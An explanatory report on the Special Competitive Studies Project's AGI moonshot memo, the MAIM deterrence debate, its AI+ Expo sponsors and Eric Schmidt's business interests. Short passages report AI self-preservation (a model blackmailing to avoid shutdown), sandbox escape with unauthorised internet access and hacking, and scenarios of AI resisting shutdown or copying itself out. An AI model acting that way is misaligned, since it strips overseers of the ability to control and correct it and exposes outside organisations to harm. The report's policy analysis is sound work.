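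The conclusion does not follow, though, because hardware can be only part of what a project needs and still be ruinously expensive. In late 2024 the biggest companies were building clusters of about 100,000 chips that cost roughly $30,000 each. The chips for one cluster cost about $3 billion, as much as the federal government was then spending on AI research in a year. Three clusters would cost $9 billion, excluding buildings, electricity and staff, and would soon be out of date. In the same month as the memo, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

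A rich country could still pay for this, as the United States did for Apollo, which cost more than $25 billion at the time. But Congress had supplied only about a fifth of the research funding the commission wanted, and the memo does not explain why a larger request would be more successful. Also, if a small company can reproduce a model for a few million dollars, a government that spent billions to build it first would have only a short lead.

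There is a better argument for parallel programmes, which concerns uncertainty. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work, and Warp Speed backed several vaccines. Suppose each of three programmes has a 30% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If all three use the same approach and therefore fail together, the probability stays at 0.30 and two of the three budgets are wasted. The project asked for "diverse" moonshots but named no alternative approaches. In early 2025 nearly all the leading developers were building large language models in broadly similar ways, so three government efforts that copied them would have been far from independent. They would also have competed with one another and with the companies for chips and researchers.

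The word "acquiring" is ambiguous, because an agency can acquire a system by building it or by buying access from the company that made it. Several purchasing programmes would be affordable, and the Special Competitive Studies Project may have meant only that, but they would have little in common with the Manhattan Project.

The project suggested paying for the rest through a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity investments. Federal budget rules make this attractive, because a loan or guarantee counts in the budget at its expected cost to the taxpayer. If the government guaranteed $10 billion of loans and expected to lose 5%, it would need an appropriation of about $500 million. A bank like this suits power stations and commercial data centres, which can repay loans with revenue from customers, much better than secret military research, which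 has no revenue.

### Attack and defence

The project thought the government had organised too late for cyber warfare and feared the same would happen with AGI. It asked the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned into weapons against the United States. Its examples were systems that design biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks by themselves or direct propaganda at Americans.

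Most of its defensive proposals aim to keep others from obtaining American technology. Officials who now track chemical, biological and radiological weapons would also cover AGI, using export controls, denial of technology and agreements with other countries. SCSP wanted strict controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers, and stronger protection against theft from companies and universities.

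Counter-proliferation has had some success with nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is scarce, hard to make and detectable. Advanced chips resemble uranium in this respect, since few factories can make them, but trained models do not. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, form a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and no government can take them back once a developer has published them. The project asked others to solve this problem. It wrote that the country needed "a simple position" on harm from open-source models but did not suggest one.

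The project treated nationalisation in much the same way, with a single line asking the government to clarify its own role and that of companies. Yet those roles differed across its three historical models. The government owned the Manhattan Project's factories and controlled their output. For Apollo, NASA commissioned companies to build the spacecraft. Under Warp Speed, companies kept their vaccines and the government financed and bought doses. The memo does not make clear whether a moonshot meant taking over OpenAI's best model, commissioning a new one or signing a large contract. The programme's cost, speed and legal basis all depend on that choice.

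### Loss of control

All the dangers in the memo come from people, namely a rival who steals a model, sabotages a laboratory or uses AGI as a weapon. The project did not discuss whether an AGI system might escape its developers' control, for example by copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Its only reference to "controllable" AGI is in a description of one of the Beijing institutes.

The omission was consistent with Schmidt's view in 2022, when he told journalists that loss of control was not what they should worry about. By January 2025, the omission was harder to justify in a plan for the government to build AGI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), published six months after the memo, starts from the same scenario, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. It identifies four priorities and seven safety features for reducing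 the risks. The Special Competitive Studies Project's plan for the Washington cluster specifies who would lead it and where it would be located, but not what tests a system must pass, who could halt the work or what would happen if a system failed a test.

The six-page memo covers academic research security and patent counts, so lack of space is a weak defence of what it omits. Companies already test their models, but a military programme built for speed might drop their procedures unless it were required to keep them.

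### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025, two months after the memo, Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. According to Fortune (2025), they warned that such an approach could backfire and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

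Their deterrence argument begins with a state that seems close to building superintelligence. Either the state succeeds and gains an advantage that nobody can reverse, or it loses control of the system and puts everyone in danger. Both outcomes would be intolerable to its rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

They also have the means. Spies or hackers could secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, a rival could attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the data centres. Knowing this, no state would expect a rush to build superintelligence to succeed, so none would attempt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believed it already described the position of the AI powers.

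The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, so it only needs to know that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival's system exists, so it needs to find out in time how far a secret project has progressed. For this reason, the paper recommends openness about data centres, including inspections, and a shared understanding of how sabotage might escalate. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

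The case against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence follows from this. A government that announced a crash programme to build superintelligence would signal to its rivals that it wanted lasting dominance, and they would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed. The original project could work in secret, and Germany and Japan could not bomb its sites in Tennessee or New Mexico. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide, because satellites can see a giant data centre and the developers may employ many foreign researchers.

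The argument depends on whether a rival would really attack. It would if it expected more harm from the AI project than from sabotaging it, including any retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, examines both sides of that comparison. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such a strike in advance and the defender could hide, disperse or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, losing the AI race would not threaten China's survival, so China has less reason to risk a war over it.

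Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders' beliefs may matter more. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may still strike. He also notes that covert sabotage is hard to trace, so the attacker expects fewer consequences and a threat of punishment is less credible. On this evidence, small acts of sabotage seem quite likely and missile strikes much less so, but small acts alone probably would not stop a determined programme. In September 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, and added that deterrence needed the right stabilising measures.

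### Can the two documents be reconciled?

They largely agree on methods. Both favour export controls, protecting model weights and trying to keep dangerous AI away from hostile groups. The project's plan to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" a rival's systems would also give the United States some of the tools that MAIM requires. But the project would act against systems already turned into weapons, whereas MAIM depends on being ready to act earlier, when a rival's AI project only seems about to succeed.

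Their aims differ much more. In its memo, SCSP promised that the United States could "secure dominance for the next century", an ambition that Schmidt and his co-authors said would provoke an attack. SCSP imagined disabling Chinese systems but did not consider whether China might do the same to the cluster outside Washington. It also chose a site near several million people, whereas the paper proposed putting such a target in a remote place.

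As written, the two documents give a president contradictory advice on whether to start a Manhattan Project. Separating AGI from superintelligence could reconcile them. The government could build or buy systems at the "competent" or "expert" level for its own use, and declare that it would go no further without an agreement. This would be coherent, but SCSP did not make that distinction, and a rival could not easily check that a programme had stopped there.

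The memo does not name Schmidt as an author, and although he chairs the project, he may not have agreed with all of it. But the project did not withdraw or amend the memo after the paper appeared. In August 2025 he moved further from it in a New York Times essay with Selina Xu. They argued that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI risked leaving the United States behind China in using existing AI.

### Other views of the problem

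Jim Mitre of RAND, who had worked with the project on its Taiwan war games, gave the Senate a broader account of the risks in the same month as Schmidt's paper. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. The table compares his five problems with the memo.

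| Mitre's problem | What the project proposed |
|---|---|
| A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that overwhelms a rival's defences | Attack and protection options for the president |
| A gradual shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI | Moonshots, money for agencies to adopt AI, a strategy team |
| Non-experts learning to make dangerous weapons | Counter-proliferation |
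| AGI that acts independently, for instance by breaking out onto the internet | Nothing |
| Instability caused by the race itself | A line on international norms |

Mitre wanted officials to understand the technology, experiment with it and plan for emergencies, including loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough, but he did not ask for a national AGI programme. His proposals cost little and remain useful whether AGI comes soon or late, which makes them easier to defend than a national programme.

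That July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a more basic objection, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). The paper welcomed the White House's new AI Action Plan for not using the term. It argued that AGI has no clear definition, that alarm about it mainly brings AI companies more users, data and revenue, and that the government would do better to work out how to deploy AI well. The point about definition is a serious one for the memo, because officials cannot run a crash programme without a way to recognise success, such as the Manhattan Project's bomb test in the desert.

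AGI could still lie ahead even if the threshold for it is vague, and governments have to prepare for consequences whose timing they cannot predict. CNAS itself has since given AGI more attention. *Superpowers and AGI*, which it published in August 2026, sets aside whether and when AGI will arrive and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

Specialists also disagree about speed. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI, when each side may misjudge the other. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that speed is the danger, because competitors already skimp on safety and the consequences grow as systems improve. Kreps's argument supports the project's memo less than it might seem to, because the project wanted secrecy about code,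 weights and research as well as speed, and secrecy would prolong the uncertainty that worries her.

By 2026 the alternatives to a sprint were more detailed. RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised as spending money now on measures that keep options open, such as safety research, ways to verify agreements and plans for a crisis. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further and describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and deliberately leaves each side able to destroy the other's computing power. That last idea is close to MAIM, but its purpose is to support an agreed delay.

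### What the project has said since

The project has not followed the memo with a major report on AGI. In October 2026, SCSP's home page featured work on robotics, quantum technology, electric vehicles, space and public opinion. The work closest to AGI was *The Open Frontier*, a report from that month on how America can win "the AI diffusion race", the contest to spread AI widely. The change of emphasis matches Schmidt's 2025 essay and the views of critics who had said that China was competing mainly on the use of AI.

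Bajraktari returned to some of the dangers in a newsletter on AI agents. NewsUSA's *The Battle to Govern Agentic AI* (2026), a ready-made feature for newspapers, quotes him and other staff. He warned that if AI helped to build better AI in a self-reinforcing loop, progress would be much faster than forecast. He also described an agent that finds weaknesses and acts without leaving a trail, but he presented it as an adversary's tool.

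According to NewsUSA, the project's experts thought that governing agents depends less on the underlying model than on the "scaffolding" around it. This includes the agent's memory, its connections to email and payment systems, its permissions, and limits such as a spending cap or required human approval. They found three gaps: nobody can reliably trace who authorised an agent's action, current rules address whether the agent finished a task but not whether it did so safely, and agents build up sensitive profiles of their users.

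This article, published on 28 July 2026, is the closest the project has come to addressing the problem of control. It offers practical advice for a bank or a government office but is less reassuring about the most capable systems. A week earlier, according to CNAS, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into another organisation's systems. The isolation that failed was a form of scaffolding. Limits on permissions work only if a system cannot or will not evade them, and whether it is willing to evade them depends on the model.

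That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers went further, asking the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The project's memo had included a line on international cooperation but did not mention China as a possible partner.

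### What the government did

No administration has created national AGI moonshots like those the project described. Several later measures resemble parts of its advice, but most have other plausible origins.

The idea of using military land is an example. In January 2025, the same month as the memo, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer sites for large AI data centres. President Trump replaced that order in July but continued to allow the use of federal land, including military bases. Both plans relied on private companies to build and run the centres, and neither put a general in charge. Both administrations saw a shortage of sites and power, though they agreed on little else about AI.

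The project had wanted a steering committee in the White House that would report to the president and launch programmes within six months. In July 2025, according to Vandenbroeck, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to require a steering committee on AGI at the Pentagon. The defence law for 2026 created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which has the more modest job of studying advanced AI and advising on policy.

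The Genesis Mission looks at first like the moonshot the project had asked for. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, with the Energy Department in the lead. Officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a summary from the University of Virginia, describes a plan to join scattered federal data, supercomputers and laboratories in a single AI platform for science. Energy Department slides (DOE, 2026) list new machines built in partnership with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia.

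The mission has a different purpose, however, which is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by applying AI to science. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* lists projects such as simulations for recycling nuclear fuel and machine learning that takes account of physical laws. None of this requires AGI, and the work takes place at civilian laboratories across the country.

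The project has promoted the mission energetically. In February 2026 its staff recorded a briefing on the mission, which the caption in SCSP (2026) called one of the most ambitious science initiatives in American history. Six days later Bajraktari interviewed Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, in a video from SCSP (2026), and in May Gil presented the mission at the project's AI+ Expo, which SCSP (2026) also recorded. These contacts came after the executive order, so they show that the project supported the policy and had access to the official running it, but not that the project inspired it. The Energy Department's laboratories had run the government's largest scientific computers for decades and did not need an outside group to suggest using them for AI.

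The project may have had a wider influence on how officials think. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names it and Schmidt among a group that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's view of AI as a race with China. But the administration never began a national AGI programme, and the memo criticised it for preferring pilots.

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The project had asked for a small group with direct access to the president, but it wanted scientists and technologists who would start building. An intelligence chief is better suited to watching rivals and preparing for threats, which is closer to the project's proposals on attack and defence. Recent events are a likelier cause of the announcement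 than the project's memo, which was 21 months old by then. OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape less than three months earlier.

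## 2022 to 2026: conferences, sponsors and contacts with officials

Senior officials have spoken at the project's public events since 2022. The largest is the AI+ Expo, where Darío Gil spoke about the Genesis Mission in May 2026. Companies pay to take part in these events, and many of them sell to the agencies that send speakers.

### From summits to an exhibition

The project took over its first conference from the commission, which held a Global Emerging Technology Summit in July 2021. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke there about making technology work for democracies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, 2021). The project kept the name for its own summit on 16 September 2022, four days after it published *Mid-Decade Challenges*. Sullivan spoke again, partly about export controls.

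The other speakers in 2022 included the second-ranking officials at the State and Defense Departments, Wendy Sherman and Kathleen Hicks, and the heads of chip and fusion companies. Saxena, who attended, reported in *Our Geopolitical Future Rests in the Hands of Technology* that Hicks admitted the Pentagon was hard to work with. Saxena also noted that the panels did not discuss skilled immigration, which the commission had made a priority. Sullivan raised it in his speech.

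In May 2023 the project held the first Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security, named after a defence secretary under President Obama who had died the previous October. At a second summit in September, Representative Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, praised the project's work in a video address (*Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks on the Threat of the CCP's Critical Technology*, 2023).

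The first Expo opened in May 2024 alongside the Exchange in the same convention centre, and the two have run together every year since. The project called the 2026 meeting the sixth Exchange, a count that is correct only if it includes the two summits. The project also holds smaller summits on single subjects, such as one on biotechnology in April 2025.

### How big the Expo is

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
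|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7–8 May | 2–4 June | 7–9 May |
| Sponsors | 29 | 36 | No figure |
| Exhibitors | 156 | 176 | Over 200 |
| Speakers | Over 400 | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| People registered | Over 11,000 | No figure | Over 18,000 |
| People attending | Over 10,000 | Over 15,000 | No figure |

All these figures come from the project. SCSP (2025) gives the totals for 2024, SCSP (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* gives the totals for 2026. The 2024 registrations come from The Washington Times (2024), which reported the project's count on opening day.

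Some of the attendance figures may be counts of registrations. The project's attendance figure for 2024 is about nine-tenths of the number who had registered by the first morning. That would be an unusually high turnout for a free event, since people lose nothing by registering and staying at home.

The figure of 20,000 for 2026 is doubtful for a similar reason. The project forecast 20,000 attendees, and ADST, a diplomatic history association that exhibited, later gave that number as the attendance. But visitors had to register to get in, and the project now claims only "18,000+" registrations. The figure of 156 exhibitors for 2025, which SCSP gave when it announced Google's sponsorship, is also doubtful. It is the same as the figure for 2024, probably because someone reused an old text.

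The growth is real on any of these counts. The next Expo, in May 2027, will last two days instead of three.

### What happens there

The event centres on an exhibition floor where companies, universities and government agencies rent booths, with stages around it for speeches and panels. SCSP's 2026 agenda also listed a demonstration stage, with 15-minute slots for Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Perplexity, and one for a Boston Dynamics robot dog. Authors discussed their books in a temporary bookshop. On the Saturday, the project invited families and offered workshops run by MIT, IBM and others.

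The drone contests attract crowds. In 2026, members of the armed forces flew against AI-controlled drones, according to *The Countdown is On* (Bajraktari, 2026). Schmidt told the 2025 audience that many competitors were young and beating "much bigger adults", and called the contest the future.

Recruiting is another large part of the event. In 2025, ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, ran a "Talent Marketplace" where employers met candidates and career coaches gave advice (ClearanceJobs, *Big Impact at Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo*, 2025). Speakers on the 2026 careers stage included people from IBM and the Labor Department, and OpenAI's head of "government go to market", whose job is to sell to agencies.

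Outside groups hold their own meetings in side rooms. In 2026 the hosts included the Atlantic Council, the Fusion Industry Association and the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, and day-long forums covered Taiwan, India, Africa and the war in Ukraine. Most of these events appear on the public agenda, but the VIP events, which sponsors get tickets to, do not. The project also sold tickets to a reception at the Waldorf Astoria hotel the night before the 2026 floor opened.

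Government agencies exhibit as well as send speakers. The National Security Agency had a small booth in 2024. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had booths, and DARPA sent its small-business office, which helps young companies work with the agency, according to DARPA's *AI+ Expo* (2025). The 2026 speakers came from further outside the security agencies and included Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Paul Atkins, Federal Communications Commission member Olivia Trusty and acting labour secretary Keith Sonderling.

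### Who pays and what they get

Schmidt's foundation is the project's main funder, but sponsors and exhibitors also help pay for the Expo. SCSP's *Sponsorship Levels & Benefits* (2025) lists four sponsorship levels for 2026.

| Level | Price | Value of the booth | Stage time | VIP tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailblazer | $300,000 | $45,000 | A talk and two demonstrations | 4 |
| Innovator | $125,000 | $20,000 | A talk and one demonstration | 3 |
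| Disruptor | $50,000 | $10,000 | A talk | 2 |
| Maverick | $25,000 | $5,000 | Half an hour in a side room | 1 |

The project's own booth values show that floor space is a small part of what sponsors buy. A Trailblazer pays $255,000 for the other benefits, which include the talk, the demonstrations, the tickets, a place on the project's podcast, a feature in its newsletter, a second booth in the careers area and the company's name on a meeting room. In 2024 the top published level cost $250,000, and SCSP (2024) offered to arrange larger packages on request.

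At list prices, the 29 sponsors of 2024 would have paid $725,000 in total if all had chosen the cheapest level. The true total was probably much higher. It is unclear how much of the Expo's cost sponsorship covered.

Sponsors develop their own talks, but the project does not let them plan to use a talk to advertise their products, and says that the subject must relate to the event's charitable purposes. The project has a tax reason for this rule, because a charity can owe tax on advertising income but generally not on sponsorship that it merely acknowledges. A company can still describe a danger in its talk without mentioning its product, and show the product at its booth. Exiger, which sells AI for tracking supply chains, sponsored the 2026 Expo and had a session there on supply chains as "a new domain of warfare".

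Palantir, whose data software the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, was the lead sponsor in 2024 (SCSP 2024). Microsoft and Google also sponsored that year. The lead sponsor in 2025 was Rhombus Power, a smaller company that makes software to help national security officials predict events and make decisions. Palantir, Microsoft and Google sponsored again, and the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton renewed their support. OpenAI and ManTech, another contractor, were also sponsors (SCSP 2025), as were the chip designers AMD, Arm and Qualcomm. One sponsor, listed as "DSU", is apparently Dakota State University, whose president, José-Marie Griffiths, had been a member of the commission. Google, Rhombus and Exiger sponsored again in 2026.

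In *AI+ Expo Registration is HERE and We're Announcing the Top Sponsor* (2025), Bajraktari wrote that when choosing sponsors, the project looks first for organisations with unusual abilities in AI and other new technologies. He had met Anshu Roy, the founder of the top sponsor, Rhombus, a couple of years earlier, and Roy had already demonstrated the company's software at the project's first summit.

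### The 2025 Expo from the floor

The 2025 Expo is the best-documented example of sponsors meeting officials, because several reporters attended. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who was by then Palantir's head of defence, appeared on a panel called "Maritime Dominance" with the Navy secretary, John Phelan, according to Mediaite's *Pro-Palestine Demonstrators Storm Stage at Event With Navy Secretary*. Palantir, which hoped to sell to the Navy, also showed Phelan its shipbuilding software at its stand and posted a picture online. Palantir's sponsorship may have included the panel, but the project could also have invited Gallagher because he had spent years working on defence and China in Congress.

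Rhombus had a similar opportunity with a foreign government. Jack Poulson reports in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions* that its staff promoted Ambient, a product for information operations, in a conversation with the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro. Poulson, a former Google researcher, is a fierce critic of the event, but his account is plausible because Rhombus was a lead sponsor with a prominent place on the programme.

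OpenAI used the Expo to publicise an existing deal. Its staff talked about the o3 model, which they had just installed on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*. Tesla demonstrated its self-driving technology while Elon Musk was pressing legislators to change the rules on autonomous vehicles. Goldman called this kind of activity "soft lobbying" and found it throughout the Expo.

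Some officials had also come to promote their state or department. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi told Goldman that he wanted to talk to the people who would decide where to invest, because his state was trying to attract data centres. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, promoted the national laboratories in an interview with Bajraktari, and a researcher from Sandia National Laboratories gave him a short demonstration, according to Sandia Lab News (2025). Another Sandia employee said that everything at the event was about competition with China.

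In a keynote, Schmidt imagined rebuilding the US armed forces from scratch, with high-flying drones that would watch the ground and send bomber drones to strike. He said that many American companies wanted to build such systems, that many of them were at the show, and that he wanted some government money to go to them. Schmidt himself has a stake in the military drone industry he was advocating for.

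Protesters from the anti-war group Code Pink and from No Tech for Apartheid interrupted Schmidt, Gallagher and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice to object to the Israeli armed forces' use of American technology in Gaza. The protesters also demonstrated at Google's booth. Poulson counted at least five interruptions before the last afternoon, when guards began searching bags for flags.

A separate dispute concerned the project's treatment of journalists. According to Poulson, who was directly involved, guards removed Jessica Le Masurier of France 24 after she questioned Palantir staff on camera about a contract with the immigration agency. They then removed Poulson and another journalist, Max Blumenthal, for filming her removal. He says the project cited its rules against filming without permission and let the two men back in, but ejected Blumenthal for good after Blumenthal questioned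 a former head of Israeli military intelligence. An organiser can reasonably limit filming on a crowded floor, but the rule also protected sponsors from awkward questions at an event that the project presents as public education.

### What reporters found in 2024

The first Expo had also mixed sales and policy. The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) opens at Palantir's stand, where a former submarine officer, under a sign about empowering "warfighters", demonstrated mapping software with a crisis near Taiwan's Kinmen island on the screen. The title is pointed because the commission had denied wanting anything like China's fusion of civilian and military industry, though, importantly, American companies can refuse to take part. Caroline Haskins, covering the same Expo for The Guardian, described a hall full of booths for the armed forces and their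 contractors, and wrote that most people there saw war as a matter of money and strategy rather than death.

The main panel that year included Schmidt; Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the lead sponsor; David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA; and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* (Poulson, 2024), Karp said that Milley had fought to get Palantir's software into the armed forces, and Milley agreed. Ten members of Congress also spoke at the Expo, among them Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The project put its video of the panel online a month later.

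### People who changed jobs

Another 2024 panel was about moving between government and technology companies. The three speakers, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had worked in government and now handled policy or public-sector work for their companies. Google's speaker, Joshua Marcuse, had run the staff of the Defense Innovation Board when Schmidt chaired it. He said a Marine lieutenant colonel was about to spend a year at Google's public-sector business, and a Google engineer had spent four months with the Air Force.

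The table gives four moves since 2021 that involve the project's staff or its speakers.

| Person | From | To | Link with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liza Tobin | National Security Council, China director | The project, 2021 | Led its work on the economy |
| Seth Center | The project, 2022 | State Department, deputy envoy for technology, 2023 | Senior policy adviser |
| Mike Gallagher | House of Representatives, until April 2024 | Palantir, August 2024 | Spoke in both jobs |
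| Anne Neuberger | White House, deputy national security adviser, until January 2025 | Adviser to the investment firm a16z | Spoke in 2025 and 2026 |

Only Tobin and Center worked for the project. Center's move matters most for the project's influence, because he went from writing about technology policy with Schmidt's funding to carrying it out in government. Tobin moved the other way, bringing the project recent knowledge of the White House's China policy. Such moves are normal in Washington, where think tanks employ people between government jobs. They give an organisation friends inside an agency, but the new official answers to the agency and may disagree with a former employer.

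Schmidt appeared before Gallagher's committee in May 2023, and Gallagher spoke at the project's summit that September as the committee's chairman. Within a year he was working for Palantir, one of the project's main corporate backers. There is no sign that the project arranged the job, and a former Marine officer who had specialised in China would have been attractive to Palantir anyway. But the sequence shows that people who meet as the project's guests can deal with each other as buyer and seller a year or two later.

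### Education or access?

Bajraktari argues that the Expo is needed because Washington makes technology policy but is not a technology city, so someone has to bring policy and technology together. The Expo is free and open to anyone, and a small company can find DARPA's small-business staff there without hiring a lobbyist. A start-up booth for 2027 costs $2,200. Federal purchasing rules encourage officials to talk to industry before they ask for bids, as long as they treat companies fairly, and an open exhibition is a better place for that than a private dinner. Officials who have seen several competing products are also harder to mislead, which may save the government money.

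The project makes a different case to sponsors. SCSP's *Become a Sponsor* offers companies "curated access" and a place in front of the people who "fund, govern, and build" American technology. Sponsors pay extra mostly for things ordinary visitors cannot have, such as guaranteed stage time and tickets to VIP events. The public side of the Expo probably makes the paid side more valuable, because officials can accept an invitation to a free educational event more easily than one from a contractor.

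Educating customers can also be a way of selling to them. Marcuse argued in 2024 that the best thing the industry could do was teach its customers how to buy something as complex as a large language model. That is true, and an official who learns about language models from Google will probably learn to want what Google does well.

If the purpose is to inform, what the speakers leave out matters. In *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, Goldman (2025) reports hearing nothing at the 2025 Expo about copyright, Musk's use of AI tools in federal agencies, or an Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. With 500 speakers, she may have missed some discussion of these topics. Critics also had some presence. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked visitors to its booth whether AI makes wars better or worse. Still, the companies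 with the most to sell had the best places on the floor, and a group like the AI Now Institute, which that week accused AI companies of seeking safe income from government contracts, would have struggled to pay for one.

### Did a contract or a policy follow?

The best candidate for a policy tied to the project is the one Sullivan described in a speech in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), he said that the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department imposed controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

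The summit probably had little effect on the rules, despite the timing, because officials usually settle a policy before they announce it and rules this technical take months to write. The content of the speech also suggests that the project had little influence. The commission had advised staying at least two generations ahead, and Sullivan was replacing that kind of target with something stricter. The speech does show the project's standing, since the White House chose its summit to explain a major change less than a year after the project began.

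Palantir's is the closest case to a contract resulting from the Expo. In December 2025, six months after Gallagher and Phelan shared a stage, the Navy announced a $448 million programme to use the company's software in shipbuilding. Palantir had shown Phelan its shipbuilding software at the Expo. But the company had sold to the armed forces for many years and had other ways to reach the Navy secretary, so the deal could easily have happened without the event. The Expo may have helped a little, but no public evidence shows that it did more.

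Rhombus also had government customers before it became a sponsor, and had worked on a Defense Intelligence Agency programme called Sable Spear. A stronger test would be the case of a company that had never sold to an agency, met its officials at an Expo and won a contract soon afterwards. Such a case would most likely turn up in officials' calendars and their messages to sponsors, which outsiders can request under FOIA.

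## 2022 to 2026: Schmidt's companies and the project's independence

At the Expo in June 2025, Schmidt said he wanted some government money to go to companies that build military drones. A month later, as chief executive of a drone company, he signed an agreement to supply Ukraine with drones. By then he also ran a rocket company, and in December he announced a business that would provide land and power for data centres. The project works on all three subjects, so the old question of whether the chairman's investments affected the commission's advice now applies to the project too.

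### What Schmidt declared in 2023

Schmidt filled in a disclosure form for the House committee on China before he testified in May 2023. He wrote that he had "numerous investments", some of them through funds that other people managed, and that he was a director, officer or adviser of companies in many industries. He named four companies: Hillspire, the family office that manages his money; SandboxAQ, which develops AI and quantum technology; Civis Analytics, which analyses data; and Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military. He also named six charities, including the project and its parent foundation.

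On the form, the House asks witnesses which interested organisations they serve, but not what they own or how much it is worth. A witness could leave out a company in which he owned a billion dollars of shares, as long as he held no post there. Schmidt also made clear that his list was incomplete. He declared no relevant federal grants or contracts in the previous three years, but that question covers only the witness and the body he represents, so Rebellion's contracts with the military did not count.

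### Drones, rockets, AI and power

Schmidt's drone business dates from 2023. The Deep Dive's *Ex-Google CEO Is Building AI-Powered Attack Drones* reports that it changed its name from Swift Beat Holdings to White Stork that August. It became Project Eagle early in 2024, soon after Forbes revealed his plans, according to UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, a copy of a later Forbes article. Project Eagle is now called Perennial Autonomy, but the name Swift Beat is also still in use. An Estonian company owns Swift Beat, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Schmidt is that company's sole beneficiary. It is unclear whether any of these companies existed when he signed the House form.

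Kudrytski (2025), in *Ukraine Signs Deal With US Drone Producer Swift Beat*, dates the agreement with Ukraine to 3 July 2025. Swift Beat planned to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, at production cost, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat have signed a memorandum*. The best later figure covers only one model, the Bumblebee V1. In *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, Rozouvan cites a source close to the company who said Ukraine had received tens of thousands of them by April 2026.

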